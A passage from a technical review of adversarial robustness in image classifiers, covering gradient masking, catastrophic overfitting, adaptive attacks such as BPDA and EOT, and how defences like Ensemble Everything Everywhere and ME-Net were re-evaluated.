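where r is any picture with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the second term changes the gap by at most about 0.003, so it hardly affects the predictions. Yet almost everywhere the gradient of the gap is proportional to r, and the map shows the chosen picture. Switching from logits to the loss or to differences between logits does not help here, because their gradients show the same picture.

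A user who knows about the staircase can remove it before computing the score. Goodfellow was more worried about cases that nobody notices. Sigmoid units, which flatten for large inputs, can saturate so far that the computer rounds their gradient to zero. CLEVER then returns a high score without warning.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training, is a similar failure that arises without special construction. If the gradient changes within the allowed set, a single step may miss the worst perturbation. For example, let the loss along the direction of the step be sin(πt), where t runs from 0 at the image to 1 at the limit. The slope at the image is positive, so the attack steps to t = 1, where the loss is 0, and misses the maximum of 1 at t = 0.5.

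In the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded around epoch 23 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18 was learning CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under the one-step attack. Then the two tests suddenly disagreed:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy under the one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
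| accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| cosine between gradients at nearby points | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Someone who used only the one-step attack would have concluded that the network had become twice as robust. The gradient at an image had become almost perpendicular to the gradient at a random point within the limit (last row), so the network was no longer locally linear.

In the researchers' one-layer network, the filter responsible for the collapse was an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Most of its ReLU units were inactive on an unaltered image, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

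Penalizing the disagreement between nearby gradients, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, prevented the collapse even at 32/255, though it made training about three times slower. This supports the view that the changing gradient causes the failure. An earlier remedy, starting the one-step attack from a random point, worked only up to 9/255, and robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255.

More steps do not always make a test reliable. Pan saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. After the collapse, robust accuracy measured using PGD with three steps of 2/255 had risen to 86%. Pan attributes this result to gradient masking, though part of the reason may be that three such steps can move a pixel at most 6/255 from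 where the attack starts.

Pan also examined the weights between a running average of the network's weights, which had stayed robust, and the weights of the collapsed network. Along this path, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Training on the one-step loss therefore did almost nothing to move the network back toward the robust weights. Resetting the weights to their running average when robustness fell prevented the collapse, if the training method kept the average robust.

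*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that catastrophic overfitting still lacks a systematic explanation, and relates it to backdoors, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *SORA* (2026) reviews remedies that add noise, adjust the step size or penalise changes in the gradient.

These experiments measured gradient direction, so they do not show whether a collapsed network's saliency map looks clean. Comparing gradients at nearby points would have revealed the collapse, which a single map could not do. The same comparison would fail on the staircase network, because nearly all the sampled gradients there are zero and therefore match.

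### Robust classifiers with poor maps

The opposite mistake is to reject a robust network because its map looks noisy. A logit shift can also cause this mistake. If the shift is g(x) = K(r·x), where r is a pattern of random noise, a large K makes every logit map look like static but doesn't change the network's robustness.

Gradients of the loss and of logit differences can also look bad in a robust network. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very fast, very small sine wave to the loss hardly changes the loss but can change its gradient enormously. The same trick works on the linear example. Let the score be

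3x₁ + 4x₂ + 0.01 · sin(10000x₁)

The wave changes the score by at most 0.01, so the boundary is still at least 9.99/5 = 1.998 away from (2, 1). But the first entry of the gradient now varies between −97 and 103 instead of being 3. With a separate wave for every pixel, an image classifier's gradient map would be noise.

SmoothGrad would give the right answer here, because averaging removes the wave and leaves the gradient (3, 4). But in the earlier example, averaging removed a wave that brought the boundary closer. The averaged map does not show whether the fluctuations it hides bring the boundary closer, so one has to attack the network to find out.

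Trained networks can also be robust and have poor maps. Adversarial training made the maps for American traffic signs noisier, and following the gradient of the robust horse-and-zebra classifier did not produce plausible zebras or horses. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, the gradients of excessively robust networks looked less natural, though these networks had also lost much of their accuracy. At the extreme, a classifier that gives every image the same label has a blank map, and no perturbation can change that label.

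## Defences with interpretable gradients that failed under stronger attacks

Goodfellow designed his staircase network to defeat the CLEVER score. Many researchers proposing defences have unintentionally built networks with a similar problem. These networks resisted standard attacks because their gradients did not lead to the adversarial examples that existed nearby. Some also had readable gradients, which made their apparent robustness more convincing.

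### Forms of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term *obfuscated gradients* for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence. They distinguish three forms:

- *shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, because the defence uses an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors;
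- *stochastic gradients* change from run to run, because the defence randomises the input or the network;
- *vanishing or exploding gradients* become too small or too large to use, usually because the defence passes its output through a network many times.

Each form calls for a different attack. Shattered gradients often come from a step h that changes the image only slightly, as the staircase does. The attacker runs the whole network forwards, but on the backward pass treats h as if it returned its input unchanged. This approximates the gradient of f(h(x)) by the gradient of f at h(x). Athalye and colleagues call this *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA).

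Against stochastic gradients, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs at every step, a method called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). Suppose the true derivative for a pixel is 1 and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single run gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging over 40 runs raises this to 74%, and over 400 runs to 98%.

Gradients vanish through repeated multiplication. If each of 100 passes through the loop multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

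Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

A masked network can withstand a standard attack because PGD takes a limited number of steps, each in the direction given by the local gradient. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along this direction for several CIFAR-10 networks. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in standard networks, and rose slowly in robust ones. In masked networks, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so a long step overshot the high-loss points. Catastrophic overfitting produces masked networks of this kind.

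A differentiable, deterministic network can also mask gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov and colleagues (2025) placed a differentiable convolutional network in front of an ordinary ResNet-18. Standard PGD lowered the combined network's accuracy only from 70% to 68%, but lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 alone to 0%. Other attacks still found adversarial examples for the combined network. Square, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, lowered the accuracy of both networks to 2%, and BPDA lowered that of the combined network to 0%.

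### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence whose gradients were readable but turned out to be masked. They worked from the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, their name for the idea that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret.

The defence makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It scales the copies up to a common size, adds noise to each, shifts them by up to three pixels and slightly alters their contrast and colour. A single network, usually a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, learns to classify all four copies together. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare the random shifts to the small, constant movements of the human eye.

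The defence also uses predictions from inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that an attack on the final answer mostly left the early and middle layers' answers unchanged. They therefore combined the layers' answers using CrossMax, a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all of that predictor's logits. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting value across predictors from all of that class's values. The class's final score is the median of the results, or the third-highest when the predictors are layers of one network.

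For example, suppose an attack has fooled the third of three predictors, and their logits for "cat" and "dog" are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10). Averaging the logits would give 1 for cat and 3.3 for dog. The first subtraction gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−10, 0), and the second changes nothing. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the ensemble still predicts "cat".

In the example, this rule makes the gap between the two final scores depend only on the second predictor, so the gradient carries no information about how to fool the other two. When an attack changes the order of the predictors, the gradient switches abruptly to that of a different predictor. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted the attacker's target to keep changing, but this can make a gradient attack fail even when the decision boundary has not moved.

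They tested the defence with AutoAttack's version for randomised networks, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Without any adversarial training, an ensemble of three such models kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the best networks on RobustBench. With light adversarial training, the ensemble reached 78.1% and 51.3%, which would have put it first on both data sets.

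These figures were uncertain even before anyone designed a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 images, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the same table lists an accuracy of 37.3% at the end of the attack, well below the headline figure. The headline figure apparently comes from classifying the finished adversarial images again with fresh random noise. If so, the network misclassified many of the images under one draw of the noise but not under the next, as expected when an attack follows stochastic gradients.

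The readable gradients seemed to rule out gradient masking. Following them changed images in ways that people could interpret, and could produce recognisable pictures from scratch. Tsipras and colleagues had already treated similar pictures from adversarially trained networks as evidence against gradient masking.

Yet the paper contains evidence that readable changes do not require a robust network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP, which have almost no robust accuracy, writing the perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions. These attacks produced recognisable images too, so the structure of the perturbation was enough to make it readable. The paper's defence builds the same structure into the network. If each pixel of the 4 × 4 copy is the average of an 8 × 8 block, the gradient through this copy is the same for all 64 pixels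 of the block. Part of the gradient is therefore coarse and free of fine noise whatever the network has learned.

### The adaptive attack and its correction

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) tested the defence with adaptive attacks. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They traced the earlier results to severe gradient masking, caused by the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions.

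Their plots of the loss around individual images showed a spiky surface, although large changes to the same images looked meaningful. The defence thus had aligned gradients without low curvature. However, most of the spikes came from the defence's randomness, so they reflect differences between runs more than the curvature of any fixed function. This randomness may also explain how the gradients could be both interpretable and misleading. An image made over hundreds of steps averages over hundreds of random draws, so the noise largely cancels and the consistent part of the gradient accumulates. An attack that relies on a few noisy gradients doesn't benefit from this averaging.

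The first version of this evaluation wrongly reported near-zero robust accuracy. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) found that the attack had exceeded its perturbation limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round treated the previous round's output as the original image, so the permitted change grew by 8/255 every time. By the fourth round the perturbation had reached about 30.5/255, and 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, who both worked on the evaluation, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. The accuracies of 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack.

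Fort maintains that the defence has some real robustness. He objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple demonstration version, and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. This is higher than the corrected evaluation found but lower than the 48% originally claimed.

He also argues that some successful attacks should not count against the defence. At a lecture in 2024, he showed an audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the network's wrong answers, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. Two chosen images and a restricted list of answers cannot show how often this happens. If people are right about 90% of the time under attacks of this size on CIFAR-10, as the 2024 scaling study estimated, images that people also misread could account for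 roughly 10 percentage points of lost accuracy on that dataset, but the corrected evaluation found a loss of 51 points.

This case shows that the hypothesis does not hold in general, but readable gradients may still accompany a little robustness. The defence's 11% accuracy under attack is better than the near-zero accuracy of standard networks, and the weakest adversarially trained network of Aggarwal and colleagues also had well-aligned gradients and slight robustness.

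### ME-Net and two detectors

Something similar happened to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which randomly discards a large share of an image's pixels, estimates the missing values from the rest, and classifies the reconstruction. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked ME-Net and twelve other published defences. All thirteen were weaker than reported, although nearly all had already faced attacks meant to be adaptive.

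ME-Net's developers used BPDA to get past the reconstruction step but did not average the gradient over the random masks. Against 200 steps of PGD with BPDA, the defence kept 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 masks, accuracy fell to 15%, and to 13% for a version with a different reconstruction method. ME-Net combined with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same architecture achieves with adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was probably too weak to find the worst perturbations.

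Tramèr and colleagues then removed the preprocessing and attacked only the underlying ResNet-18. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, and its gradients were highly interpretable, although it was trained only on masked and reconstructed images, not on adversarial examples. The interpretable gradients therefore did reflect some real robustness, but a person looking at them could not have told whether robust accuracy was 10% or 35%.

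Another of the thirteen defences trained a separate detector for each class on adversarial examples. Its developers showed that raising a detector's score without limit turned an image into a meaningful picture of the class. But their attack tried only to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do by raising every detector's score equally, leaving the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to the others, trying each wrong class in turn. With the detectors rejecting 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

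AmI, a 2018 detector of adversarial images for face recognition, relied on interpretability more directly. It identified neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses, strengthened them in a second copy of the network, and rejected any image on which the two copies disagreed. However, attackers can still change the activations of these neurons. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini showed that attackers could evade the detector, and that it added essentially no protection against attacks that seek any wrong answer rather than a specific one.

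### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) shows that a network can have small gradients without being robust. Zou and colleagues trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. For each image, the network chose a class, at random half of the time, and received a reward if the class was right. The table shows the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Networks labelled "adversarial" also trained on one-step adversarial examples.

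| Test | Standard | Reinforcement | Adversarial | Reinforcement and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered images, PGD experiment | 90.74% | 88.50% | 90.11% | 87.63% |
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| AutoAttack, first attack | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| AutoAttack, last attack (Square) | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |
| examples made on the standard network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |

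Reinforcement learning alone seems to make the network eleven times as robust under PGD, but the advantage almost disappears under AutoAttack and under transferred examples. The PGD result should have aroused suspicion by itself. Its ℓ2 limit was 7, enough to change every pixel value by 32/255, while the best network on RobustBench keeps 87% at a limit of only 0.5. (AutoAttack left the standard network with more accuracy than PGD did, so the two tests probably used different limits.)

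Zou and colleagues measured gradients during the attack to find out why PGD failed. The gradient's length was about 0.1 in the reinforcement-trained network and 0.6 in the standard one. The cosine between successive gradients was about −0.2 in the reinforcement-trained network, so successive steps partly cancelled out, compared with 0.8 in the standard one. PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3. Steps in the same direction would reach the distance limit of 7 after 24 steps, but 250 steps in unrelated directions would typically move the image only 0.3 · √250, or about 4.7.

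The researchers describe the loss surface as flatter, based partly on a plot around one image. The gradient is small, but its direction is unstable. On unaltered images, even the difference in size is slight (an average length of 1.95 against 2.16). They conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

They also recommend combining it with adversarial training, which gave the best AutoAttack results in the table. Some of this gain may be real, but the combined network still shows signs of gradient masking. PGD examples made on the network itself left it with 46.9% accuracy, while examples made on the adversarially trained network without reinforcement learning left it with 22.6%. An attack that uses the network's own gradients should lower its accuracy more than one transferred from another network.

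### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence masks its gradients:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps;
- attacks without access to the gradients succeed more often than attacks with access;
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

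Comparing attacks in this way takes little compute and would have revealed the weaknesses of the reinforcement-trained networks and Boytsov's front end. But a defence can pass this test and still fail under a stronger attack. Gomes measured the accuracy of a defence called Feature Scatter as 67.5% under PGD at 8/255 and 67.0% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Unlimited PGD always succeeded. Both results were consistent with a robust defence, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%.

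AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Boytsov and colleagues combined their front end with adversarial training in a randomised ensemble, which kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Randomness can also weaken gradient-free attacks, because a change in the output may come from the noise instead of the perturbation. For the ResNet-18 with the front end, using three networks instead of one raised accuracy under the gradient-free Square attack from 2% to 48%, but BPDA still reduced it to about 0%. Both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on randomised defences should therefore average over the randomness.

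Plotting the loss around several images helps to choose the attack. If the loss rises sharply and then falls, the attack may need smaller steps or more starting points. If the surface changes between repeated plots, the evaluator should average over runs before checking for spikes. A two-dimensional plot covers very little of a 3,072-dimensional input space, so a smooth plot is weak evidence of robustness.

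Evaluators can also test the attack itself by modifying the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the limit, then checking whether the attack finds one. Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed only 60% of such tests, so it cannot support a claim that no adversarial examples exist. The error in their own first version shows why evaluators should also measure the distance between each finished adversarial example and the original image.

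Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. In their experience, the best attack was usually simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. It used a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Attacking a defence's parts separately can show which part, if any, provides the robustness.

Certificates avoid this problem where they are available. For example, randomized smoothing computes its guarantee only from the classifier's predictions on noisy images, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. But a certificate for one norm may give only a weak guarantee for another. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of only about 2.3/255, far below the 8/255 usually tested.

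### Attributions as a prompt for inspection

Attributions can still help an evaluator choose the next attack. A blank map from an accurate network suggests shattered or vanishing gradients, so BPDA would be a sensible attack to try. If the map of the same image changes from run to run, the defence is randomised, and the attack should average gradients over several runs. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net, the readable gradients of the underlying classifier helped them understand why their attack had not reduced accuracy to 0%.

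They used interpretability again when deciding whether to stop attacking the class detectors. The meaningful pictures were one reason they believed that 37% was close to the true robust accuracy, although the same pictures had accompanied the earlier estimate of 55%. Their other reasons were that the defence and their attack were both simple, and that using more steps and more starting points lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.
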